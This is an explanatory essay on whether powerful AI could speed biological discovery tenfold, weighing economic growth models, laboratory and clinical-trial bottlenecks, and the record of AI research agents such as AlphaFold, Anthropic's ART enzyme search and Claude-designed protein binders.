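Millions of AI researchers could sometimes shorten a series of experiments by preparing for several results in advance. Suppose a project has five steps, and each experiment has ten possible results that each call for a different next experiment. A laboratory could run every version of all five steps at the same time, which would take 18 months and 11,111 experiments instead of five. If AI could correctly narrow each set of ten results to two, 31 experiments would be enough. Intelligence would then be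 very valuable, even though it wouldn't make any single experiment faster. The method fails when a step needs something physical from the previous step, such as a new microscope or a strain of mice.

Amodei's third premise is that chains like this account for only a minority of discoveries. If half of all pivotal inventions came from such chains and sped up by only a third, while the other half sped up tenfold, the total rate would be 5.7 times what it is now. If chains accounted for a quarter, it would be 7.8 times. How close the gain comes to tenfold therefore depends on the premise, but discovery would still speed up if the premise were wrong.

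MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic possibility, in which the rate of progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. A growing population of AI researchers would start with the work that is easiest to do in parallel, and eventually most of them would have nothing useful to do but wait for results. Making progress ten times faster would then take about 160,000 times as many researchers, instead of 22 times as many. They calculate that 10 million times as much research effort would make progress about 13 times faster, even if discoveries did not become harder to make. They concede that their case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on this assumption.

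### Can thinking replace experiments?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. In their main model, they measure progress by economic productivity and assume that research productivity keeps falling. Research effort would have to jump about 22-fold to raise the rate of progress tenfold, and then grow by 40 percent a year to keep it there. Including the initial jump, research effort would increase about 600-fold over the ten years.

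They expect AI to provide far more than that. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches the total effort of human researchers, which multiplies it about 10 million times. They allow for the need for laboratories with the formula

research effort = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

where *C* is thinking and *P* is physical work and equipment. The powers reflect the share of research spending that goes on labour, about 70 percent. With no extra laboratories, a tenfold rate now takes about 80 times as much thinking instead of 22 times. That is a small price if thinking grows by a factor of millions.

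They give practical reasons to expect this kind of substitution. AI researchers could get more out of old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the remaining experiments. Society would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories.

They also argue that overall progress does not depend on the slowest field, so a century of progress could come from subjects such as mathematics and computer science even if medicine made none. This argument is less useful to Amodei, because it means their forecast could be right even if his was wrong.

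In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, one of the four economists who measured falling research productivity, expects a much slower acceleration. He argues that the economy consists of "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else until somebody improves them. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's summary of his argument, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

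One of his examples of a weak link is that people still have to decide which hypothesis a computer should test. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would make that decision itself. In biology, the weak links would more likely be physical.

The formal version is by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, output rises by a factor of

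(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They set σ at 0.3. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share they assign to thinking jobs, would then raise output by just under a fifth. The formula is closely related to Benjamin Jones's ceiling, because σ equals 1/(1 + |θ|). With σ at 0.5 (θ = −1), making half the tasks infinitely productive doubles output. Benjamin Jones gets a factor of 4 instead of 2 because a laboratory in his model can also reallocate its budget.

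In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, slow growth can speed up because automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. In theory, income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Charles Jones assumes.

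Their historical evidence also suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving machines at old ones. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth. But they identified the automated tasks by asking an AI research tool, and the results are sensitive to its answers. For example, their main estimate is that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation was half as fast as the tool reported.

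Both sides also assume that discoveries become harder to make. But EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, which found that companies now get, if anything, more ideas for each dollar of research. That would make it easier to speed up discovery, but the ideas might still fail to spread through the economy.

They disagree about the value of σ. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula in which σ is 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. Suppose thinking increases a millionfold while laboratories stay the same, and both sides accept a 70 percent share for thinking and a λ of 0.75. Discovery then becomes about 1,400 times faster if σ is 1, but only about 2.5 times faster if σ is 0.5.

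If σ were 1 in biology, researchers could cut their laboratory work to a thousandth of its present level and keep up the same rate of discovery by doing about 19 times as much thinking. This is implausible, because biologists who could hardly run any experiments would soon be unable to tell which of their ideas were true. For large changes, σ is therefore probably below 1 in most of biology, and a tenfold gain would depend on AI taking over or speeding up laboratory work.

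Thinking can replace some experiments almost completely, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to determine as many protein structures as AlphaFold predicted in one year. AlphaFold could do this only because it had learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

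## What in biology cannot be sped up by thinking alone?

How far thinking can replace laboratory work depends on what makes that work slow. Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and scientists often need one experiment's result before they can plan the next.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
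- Complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- Human constraints. Laws, habits and fears can hold back a technology that works, as he thinks they did with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

In his view, only physical laws are absolute limits, and intelligence can find ways around the others given time, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces a slow animal experiment. His forecast requires much of this to happen within five to ten years.

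### Waiting for cells and animals

Most experiments in molecular biology involve cloning, which means copying a piece of DNA, joining it into a loop and putting it into living cells. McCarty writes that this takes up to a week, because each step lasts between several hours and a day. Much of that time goes on waiting for cells to multiply. A single cell has to double 24 times to become about 17 million:

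| Cells | Time to double | Time for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium | 9.4 minutes | 3.8 hours |
| *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium | 20 minutes | 8 hours |
| Human cells | About a day | 24 days |

McCarty suggests switching to *Vibrio*, breeding faster-growing strains of *E. coli*, trimming its genome so that it copies itself sooner, or cloning DNA without any organism. Doubling the growth rate, or avoiding growth altogether, could take a day or two off many experiments. Clever people or AI systems could solve these problems. But researchers who need to know how human cells respond to a drug cannot replace those cells with *Vibrio*.

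Work with animals is even slower. A mouse pregnancy lasts three weeks and the young need another six to eight weeks before they can breed, so each generation takes about ten weeks. Testing whether a drug extends a mouse's life takes more than two years. Alzheimer's disease takes decades to develop in people.

Cost also limits how many experiments biologists can run. The price of synthetic DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to $0.10, but McCarty reports that it stopped falling around 2020. A protein with 1,000 building blocks needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300, so the DNA for testing 10,000 such computer-designed proteins would cost $3 million. AI makes proteins cheaper to design but not to test. McCarty would like the price of DNA to fall another hundredfold, which would reduce the bill to $30,000.

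### Missing data

Biologists often cannot predict the result of even a simple experiment. McCarty writes that when they move a plant gene into *E. coli*, nobody knows whether the bacterium will make a working protein until someone tries it. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 genes have unknown functions. Genes can also make up for the loss of other genes. When scientists deleted the gene for an important protein called Akt1 in mice, about 40 percent died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal.

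More data of the existing kind might not help. Most methods measure one type of molecule at one moment, and many kill the cell. Amodei recalls that the protein measurements he once collected did not show which cells the proteins came from, or where in the cell they had been. McCarty wants tools that follow living cells over time, such as Live-seq, which extracts a tiny sample of a cell's contents without killing it. Enough data of this kind might allow researchers to build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace some experiments. Amodei similarly values pivotal inventions because they help scientists overcome complexity and poor data. But collecting data with each new tool takes more laboratory time.

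In other cases the data exist, but AI systems have trouble retrieving them. In a test reported by Anthropic in 2026, Laura Luebbert and colleagues gave several AI agents 120 realistic requests for data on 40 viruses from NCBI Virus, a public collection of virus sequences. They compared the number of sequences each agent found with answers they had verified by hand. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9 percent for the worst agent to 91.3 percent for the best.

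One request was for long Ebola sequences collected from people in Africa in the first half of 2014. The correct total was 266. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, found 106 on its first attempt, 15 on its second and 5 on its third. Such errors can change a scientific conclusion. The correct sequences suggest that the viruses in that outbreak shared an ancestor in January 2014, but one of Claude's sets gave a date of April 2014 and another gave 1922.

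The agents usually understood the request. They failed because much of the database's filtering works only through its website, its labels are inconsistent, and a program has to combine records from several sources. The researchers therefore wrote a tool called gget virus, which retrieves the sequences using fixed rules. With it, every agent scored above 90 percent and the best reached 99.7 percent. Luebbert thinks better models may soon manage without the tool. This obstacle is therefore probably temporary, but measurements that nobody has made are a more lasting problem.

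### What robotic laboratories can do unattended

Robots already run some experiments around the clock. At the biotechnology company Recursion, a robotic system treats cells, photographs them through microscopes and can complete up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). At the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials, robots mix powders, bake them and analyse the products about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If a rack jams or a sample spills at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed. The A-Lab had to correct a 2023 paper after other scientists questioned whether its materials were really new.

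AI systems can also choose the experiments. In early 2026, OpenAI connected an agent to robotic equipment at Ginkgo Bioworks and had it look for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. After more than 36,000 reactions, it had cut the cost to 40 percent below a published benchmark. People still had to supply the right questions and constraints, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

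Lab automation can cost anywhere from tens of thousands to tens of millions of dollars. *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* lists prices of $25,000 to $35,000 for a robotic arm and $40,000 to $100,000 for a machine that moves liquids between tubes. Scientific American describes a $1 million system for isolating microbes from cows' guts, run by one engineer and one microbiologist, and a $47 million Ginkgo system at a US national laboratory.

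For much everyday research, the main obstacle to automation is the effort of setting up each procedure. *Heuristics for lab robotics* estimates that an engineer needs about 40 hours to automate a moderately complex one, at a cost of $4,000. That is 40 cents a run over 10,000 runs, but $80 a run over 50. If each automated run saves $20 in labor, the laboratory breaks even after 200 runs. Researchers often change a procedure long before then, so they do the work by hand. AI could help a great deal by writing the robots' instructions. If this cut the setup time to four hours, the laboratory would break even after 20 runs.

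People are still better than robots at delicate work and at noticing the unexpected. The biologist Sam Rodriques, quoted by McCarty, spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To find the leak, a robot would have needed to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects humanoid robots to take over tasks such as handling mice and slicing tissue in the coming years. R&D World's *The self-driving lab* describes a proposal that would keep people involved by requiring human checks between the stages of an automated project, however capable the machines are.

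AI can also speed up a laboratory that has no robots. A laboratory manager who commented on *Heuristics for lab robotics* said preparation accounts for 80 percent of success at the bench and carrying out the steps for only 5 percent. After two weeks of using an AI agent to write protocols and keep records, the manager reported getting two to three times as much done. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that physical work takes up less of a biologist's time than outsiders might suppose.

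### What clinical trials require

Amodei's fourth premise, that medicine follows from pivotal inventions, depends on tests in people. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials after animal testing:

- Phase 1 checks safety and how the body processes the drug, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers.
- Phase 2 gives the drug to patients, to find a suitable dose and look for early signs of benefit.
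- Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

About 10 percent of the drugs that enter trials succeed, according to Teslo, and on average 57.8 percent of those in Phase 3 pass it. If regulators approve nearly every drug that passes, only about 17 percent of the drugs that enter trials reach Phase 3.

Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. If every drug worked, companies would need a tenth as many development programmes for the same number of approvals, which would save a lot of money. But they would still have to recruit patients for each trial, treat them and wait for the outcome.

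Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is Teslo's main example. Rats lose bone after researchers remove their ovaries, much as women do after menopause, and their responses to drugs predict human responses so well that 83.7 percent of Phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. Trials have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are infrequent and unpredictable. A Phase 3 trial therefore typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

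### Better tests or more of them?

For many other diseases, drugs look promising in the laboratory and then fail in patients. Scannell argues that finding good drugs depends above all on predictive validity, which is how closely a laboratory model's ranking of drugs matches the ranking they would get from tests in patients. The model may be an animal, a dish of cells or a computer program.

A simple calculation shows why a better model can be worth more than a larger number of tests. Suppose a company tests many candidates and develops the one with the best laboratory score. If laboratory scores and benefits to patients both follow bell curves, then

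expected benefit = *r* × *m*

where *r* is the correlation between the score and the benefit, and *m* is how far the best score lies above the average. The table gives the expected benefit in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Candidates tested | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 3.08 |
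| 100,000 | 2.19 | 2.63 | 3.51 |

With 1,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 does as much good as testing ten times as many. At a correlation of 0.8, a laboratory that tests 100 candidates can expect a better drug than one that tests 10,000 at 0.5. The discussion of *Heuristics for lab robotics* includes a stronger result, that raising the correlation by 0.1 can improve the odds that a chosen drug works more than testing 100 times as many candidates does.

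Albergotti expects AI to produce breakthroughs in biology through trial and error on an industrial scale. By contrast, Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, which develops AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments. Beam has a commercial interest in this view, but the table supports it for drugs, if the intelligence is used to improve the tests.

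Good models are scarcest where patients most need new drugs. Scannell points out that accurate animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure led to excellent drugs, and that companies now have little reason to keep using those models because the drugs are available as cheap generics. For other diseases, researchers may keep using a poor model for decades because they have nothing clearly better.

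AI could help design better models, but it needs suitable data. Teslo notes that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on cells and animals, which represent human biology imperfectly. Better predictions therefore require more data from people, and early trials are the main way to get it.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The software ranked possible targets using tissue data, gene networks and scientific literature (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*). The first molecules it designed blocked TNIK well, but liver enzymes broke them down too quickly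 and they dissolved poorly, so chemists had to make and test improved versions.

Insilico gave the planned dates at a briefing reported by Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies the target |
| About mid-2021 | It chooses the molecule to develop |
| March 2024 | It publishes Phase 1 results from 78 healthy people |
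| 2025 | It publishes Phase 2a results from 71 patients |
| September 2026 | The first patient enters Phase 3 |
| November 2028 | The last patient joins (planned) |
| December 2029 | First Phase 3 results (planned) |
| September 2030 | Approval (hoped for) |

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 dose on 9 September. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said at a July briefing that AI speeds up the work until a company has a drug candidate, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

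The stage up to choosing a molecule traditionally takes 2.5 to 4 years, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), and took about 18 months for rentosertib, so AI saved about 1 to 2.5 years. If approval comes on schedule, the whole process will have taken nearly 11 years instead of about 12 to 13, a speedup of 1.1 to 1.2 times. Even if AI had made that stage instantaneous, it would have saved only about another 18 months.

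Recruitment will take longer than treatment in Phase 3. Each of the 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but Insilico expects to need 26 months to recruit them all. With about 50 hospitals and clinics taking part, each would enrol an average of one patient every four months. Patients are not that scarce. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.8 new cases a year per 100,000 people in the United States. At that rate, China, where the trial is based, would have about 95,000 new cases a year. Not all would qualify, but with more money and better organisation, the company could probably fill the trial sooner.

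No one yet knows whether rentosertib works. In the Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. These groups had only 18 and 17 patients, as AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. Companies often run a larger Phase 2b trial next, but Insilico chose to skip it in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Skipping it saves time but increases the risk of an expensive failure.

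### Would stronger drugs get through faster?

Rentosertib's timeline reflects today's trials. Amodei's main reply is that stronger drugs would need smaller and shorter trials. The average new cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need many patients to tell whether the benefit outweighs the side effects.

The statistics support him. Suppose 1 percent of untreated osteoporosis patients have a fracture each year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that prevents 30 percent of fractures, a trial has to continue until about 250 patients have had a fracture. With 10,000 patients, that takes about three years. If the drug prevents 70 percent of fractures, 22 are enough, and a trial with 3,400 patients would reach that number in one year.

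The COVID-19 vaccine trials produced clear results within months because the vaccines had a large effect and so many people were catching the virus. Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Trials for chronic diseases are harder to shorten, because a drug may need years to show its benefit and a short trial would miss side effects that appear later. A new drug also has less room for a large effect when good generics already exist.

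Trials can finish sooner if regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that reliably predicts the benefit. An osteoporosis trial, for example, could measure bone density instead of fractures. Regulators rely on surrogates for about 92 percent of approvals in blood cancers but only about half in solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment and attributed the difference to shorter trials.

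Teslo agrees that AI could search existing trial data for better surrogates. But getting bone density accepted as a surrogate took 12 years, mainly because the data were scattered among companies, nobody had much incentive to pay for the work, and the approval process was slow and opaque. To use a surrogate for ageing, which Amodei also hopes to treat, researchers would first have to show that a change in some marker predicts a longer life.

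Changing the rules could save time without any new science. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the organisers notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that this gets drugs to the first volunteers about twice as fast as in the United States. Amodei suggests that AI could help improve the trial system or create places with less bureaucracy, but governments would have to agree.

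His fourth premise depends heavily on how much these changes achieve together. US regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in 2023, 11 years after the 2012 papers, and the first drug based on RNA interference took 20 years. If powerful AI produced pivotal inventions at a steady rate for ten years, and each took 11 years to lead to a treatment, none would do so within the decade. With a delay of five years, half would, and with a delay of two years, 80 percent would. Many of the first new treatments would probably come from existing tools such as CRISPR and mRNA, which have a head start.

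## What have AI research agents discovered so far?

An AI research agent carries out research steps by itself over hours or days, using software, databases or laboratory equipment. These agents came into wide use only in 2025 and 2026, so their record is short. We can still judge it by the rule used to compile the list of 37 pivotal inventions. A technique qualifies only if several branches of biology use it and it made new work possible. One AI system, AlphaFold, is already on the list, but it is not an agent.

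### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its building blocks, the amino acids. The shape largely determines what the protein can attach to, and therefore what it does. AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, first gathers related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across these sequences, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on known structures turns such clues into coordinates for the atoms and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a blind test in 2020, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best method.

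Since 2022, biologists have had free access to more than 200 million predicted protein structures, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had determined by then. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (2025) reports more than 3 million users in over 190 countries. Many must be students or occasional visitors, since the United States has only about 500,000 life-science researchers. Still, few research tools have spread so quickly. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, four years after the blind test, compared with eight years for CRISPR.

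AlphaFold has also helped biologists find protein interactions they had not measured. In 2024, Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna used it to look for the proteins that join sperm to egg. AlphaFold predicted that a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, forms a complex with two familiar ones. The group then removed the Tmem81 gene from zebrafish and mice, and the males were infertile.

AlphaFold's predictions do not replace experiments. Terwilliger and colleagues compared them with raw data from protein crystals and found errors even in some of the parts AlphaFold scored as most reliable. Google DeepMind cites an analysis in which researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures than others. Active laboratories may have been the first to adopt it, but AlphaFold could also have helped, because a predicted shape makes experimental data easier to interpret.

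AlphaFold has a good claim to its place on the list because it made new work possible as well as speeding up existing work. It mostly saves time for a single protein, but it can also predict the structures of millions of proteins, which no laboratory could determine. Biologists can now search for proteins by shape and find distant relatives whose sequences no longer look alike. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, Jennifer Doudna's group used machine learning to trace the history of one CRISPR system and find new enzymes.

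Human researchers at DeepMind invented AlphaFold, choosing the problem and designing the network. AlphaFold shows that an AI system can be a pivotal invention, but Amodei's forecast depends on AI systems making such inventions.

### Anthropic's enzyme search

The best-known attempt by AI agents to find a new CRISPR began in spring 2026, when Anthropic set up a group to see whether general AI models could make such discoveries systematically. Anthropic's announcement links this aim to Amodei's 2024 essay.

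The agents searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them as a defence against viruses, and biologists have turned some into laboratory tools. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they wanted to use agents because a conventional computer search finds only systems with the features its designers specified, and misses those with unexpected features. People can notice such features, but there are too few experts to look through the databases, which double in size every four years.

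Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how the search ran:

1. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude Mythos 5 one research brief, which was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, or groups of similar proteins.
2. One agent planned and ran each task, and a second reviewed it. Agents opened new tasks as they went.
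3. They collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases and scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with them.
4. They sent 19 reports to the human scientists.

This took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, with no human input along the way. The agents processed 215.6 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), or about 227,000 per session.

The discovery that Anthropic announced came from a side investigation. One agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Yoon and colleagues examined the model's internal activity and traced the observation to signals that respond to repeated DNA.

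The system, called ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), occurs in "jumbo" phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It has three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene of unknown function, and an array of 3 to 21 repeated units, each about 200 letters long. The array resembles the one in CRISPR, but the system lacks the *cas* genes that CRISPR depends on.

People contributed more than the brief suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Anthropic's announcement limits their role to the first prompt and the laboratory work, but the company's technical report describes a second phase in which the human authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote the code. Amodei said that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The brief also drew on human expertise about where to search. Two of these authors, Matthew Durrant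 and Nicholas Perry, had led the discovery of another RNA-guided system, bridge RNA, in 2024, and knew which enzymes were likely to have interesting neighbours.

### What ART does

Human scientists then studied ART in the laboratory and found that cells produce a set of distinct short RNAs from the array, which suggests that it has a function. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection.

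The resemblance to CRISPR depends on whether these RNAs guide an enzyme, as CRISPR's do. Constantin reports that only a handful of known systems share ART's set of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. But Anthropic's scientists have not shown that ART's enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) explains that they still have to find out what the RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the phage controls the system. Anthropic still described the system's function as unknown when it updated its announcement on 28 October.

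Many biologists objected to calling Claude's finding a "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post by one of them, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly. The post argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* divides the path to a breakthrough into three steps: finding an odd sequence, learning what its enzyme does and making the enzyme do something useful. Claude completed the first step. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the new part was the pattern beside it.

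The history of CRISPR supports the objection, because 25 years passed between the first observation of the repeats and their use in gene editing. ART is roughly where CRISPR was in the early 1990s, and nobody would call CRISPR pivotal if biologists had stopped there.

On the other hand, nobody could have worked out the function of repeats that nobody had noticed. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang reviewed the preprint and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Some of the argument is about whether software deserves credit at all. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject the view that a discoverer must have human-like understanding or self-awareness. The question of credit is fair, but it doesn't affect the rate of discovery, which depends on whether ART turns out to be useful and how long people would have taken to find it without Claude.

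### Did another team find it first?

Four days after the announcement, a report by Carl Zimmer in The New York Times, republished by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), gave evidence on how long people would have taken. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, since first finding them in jumbo phages in 2022. The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published any of this.

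Mestre's team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given it unpublished information. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models, and stopped using Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre later told CNN that ART was "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen work (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why*). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

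No published evidence settles the matter. The session records suggest that Claude noticed the pattern by reading the DNA, not from memory, but they can't show why an agent was looking at that stretch of DNA. A good test would be to rerun the search several times with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team began using Claude. If that model still often found the repeats, a leak would be an unlikely explanation.

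Even if Claude found ART independently, this looks like another multiple discovery, and Claude may have brought publication forward by only months or perhaps a year or two. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us" know about these systems, and at least one group was already working on this one. The saving in labour is more impressive. The agents took less than a day to get from the enzymes to the repeats, while the Copenhagen team took up to three years, although they were surely doing other things as well.

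### The same search without agents

Biologists were using computers to find new relatives of CRISPR well before AI agents could help. The largest such search, described in *Uncovering the functional diversity of rare CRISPR-Cas systems with deep terascale clustering* (Altae-Tran, Kannan and colleagues, 2023), used an algorithm called FLSHclust.

FLSHclust groups similar proteins without comparing every pair, which would take about 32 billion billion comparisons for the 8 billion proteins in the database. It cuts each protein into short overlapping stretches, ignores a few positions in each, and puts stretches that match at the remaining positions into the same bucket. It then compares proteins only if they share a bucket. The number of steps grows in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of proteins, so this database takes roughly 260 billion steps. A second program then searched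 for groups whose genes regularly sit near CRISPR arrays.

| | FLSHclust (2023) | Claude agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 8 billion proteins | 1.9 billion protein clusters |
| Target | Genes near CRISPR arrays | New reverse transcriptase systems |
| Passed to people | About 130,000 clusters | 19 reports |
| New systems announced | 188 | 1 |
| Systems with a function shown in the laboratory | 4 | 0 so far |

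FLSHclust is well ahead on results. In work also led by Zhang, Altae-Tran and colleagues tested three new systems that cut DNA and adapted them for gene editing, and showed that a fourth acts on RNA. In 2025, according to MIT News, Zhang's group ran another search, starting from the part of the Cas9 protein that holds its guide RNA. The search led to a family of compact RNA-guided systems that the group used to cut DNA in human cells.

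The third row shows the agents' advantage, which is that they left less for people to review. People had to sort through the FLSHclust results by hand, about 700 clusters for each new system, after spending a long time designing the software. The agents wrote their own analysis and produced a set of results that one person could read in a day or two. They also found something that did not fit a definition given in advance. The two searches had different targets, so the comparison is not a fair one, but it suggests that agents save expert attention more than they increase the number of finds.

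This saving would quickly create a shortage of biologists to study what the searches find. If tokens cost an average of $25 per million, one search would cost about $5,400, and Anthropic could run 1,000 searches of other enzyme families for $5.4 million. If each search found one promising system, and one biologist costing $150,000 a year needed two years to work out what it does, the laboratory work would occupy 1,000 biologists for two years and cost $300 million, with the searches making up less than 2 percent of the total bill.

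### Proteins that bind

AI agents have a better record where a laboratory test quickly gives a clear result. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the task was to design minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking it.

Anthropic gave two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, scientific papers, internet access and a large amount of computing power. Without further scientific guidance, the models chose which part of each target to bind, ran existing protein-design programs, improved the results and picked the designs to test. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that they used 24 combinations of these programs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio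 and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

| Setup | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Typical campaign by people | 10–15% |
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |

Of Claude's 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and at least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. For RBX1, a protein that marks other proteins for destruction, 40 percent of Mythos Preview's designs worked in the single-target setup, compared with 3.7 percent of the entries in an earlier competition. For another target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, none of 90 designs worked. Only Opus 4.8, the less capable model overall, succeeded against TNFα, the inflammatory protein that the drug Humira blocks, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

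The comparison with the typical campaign is rough because the data on typical campaigns come from a public collection covering other targets. Most of Claude's targets were also standard benchmarks that other researchers had studied extensively. Even so, a doubled hit rate is useful. If every design had the same independent chance of working, a laboratory would need to test 23 designs for a 95 percent chance of at least one binder at a hit rate of 12.5 percent, but only 10 at Claude's overall rate of 26.8 percent. That would cut the cost of testing by more than half. Testing would still take weeks, and turning a binder into a drug would still take years.

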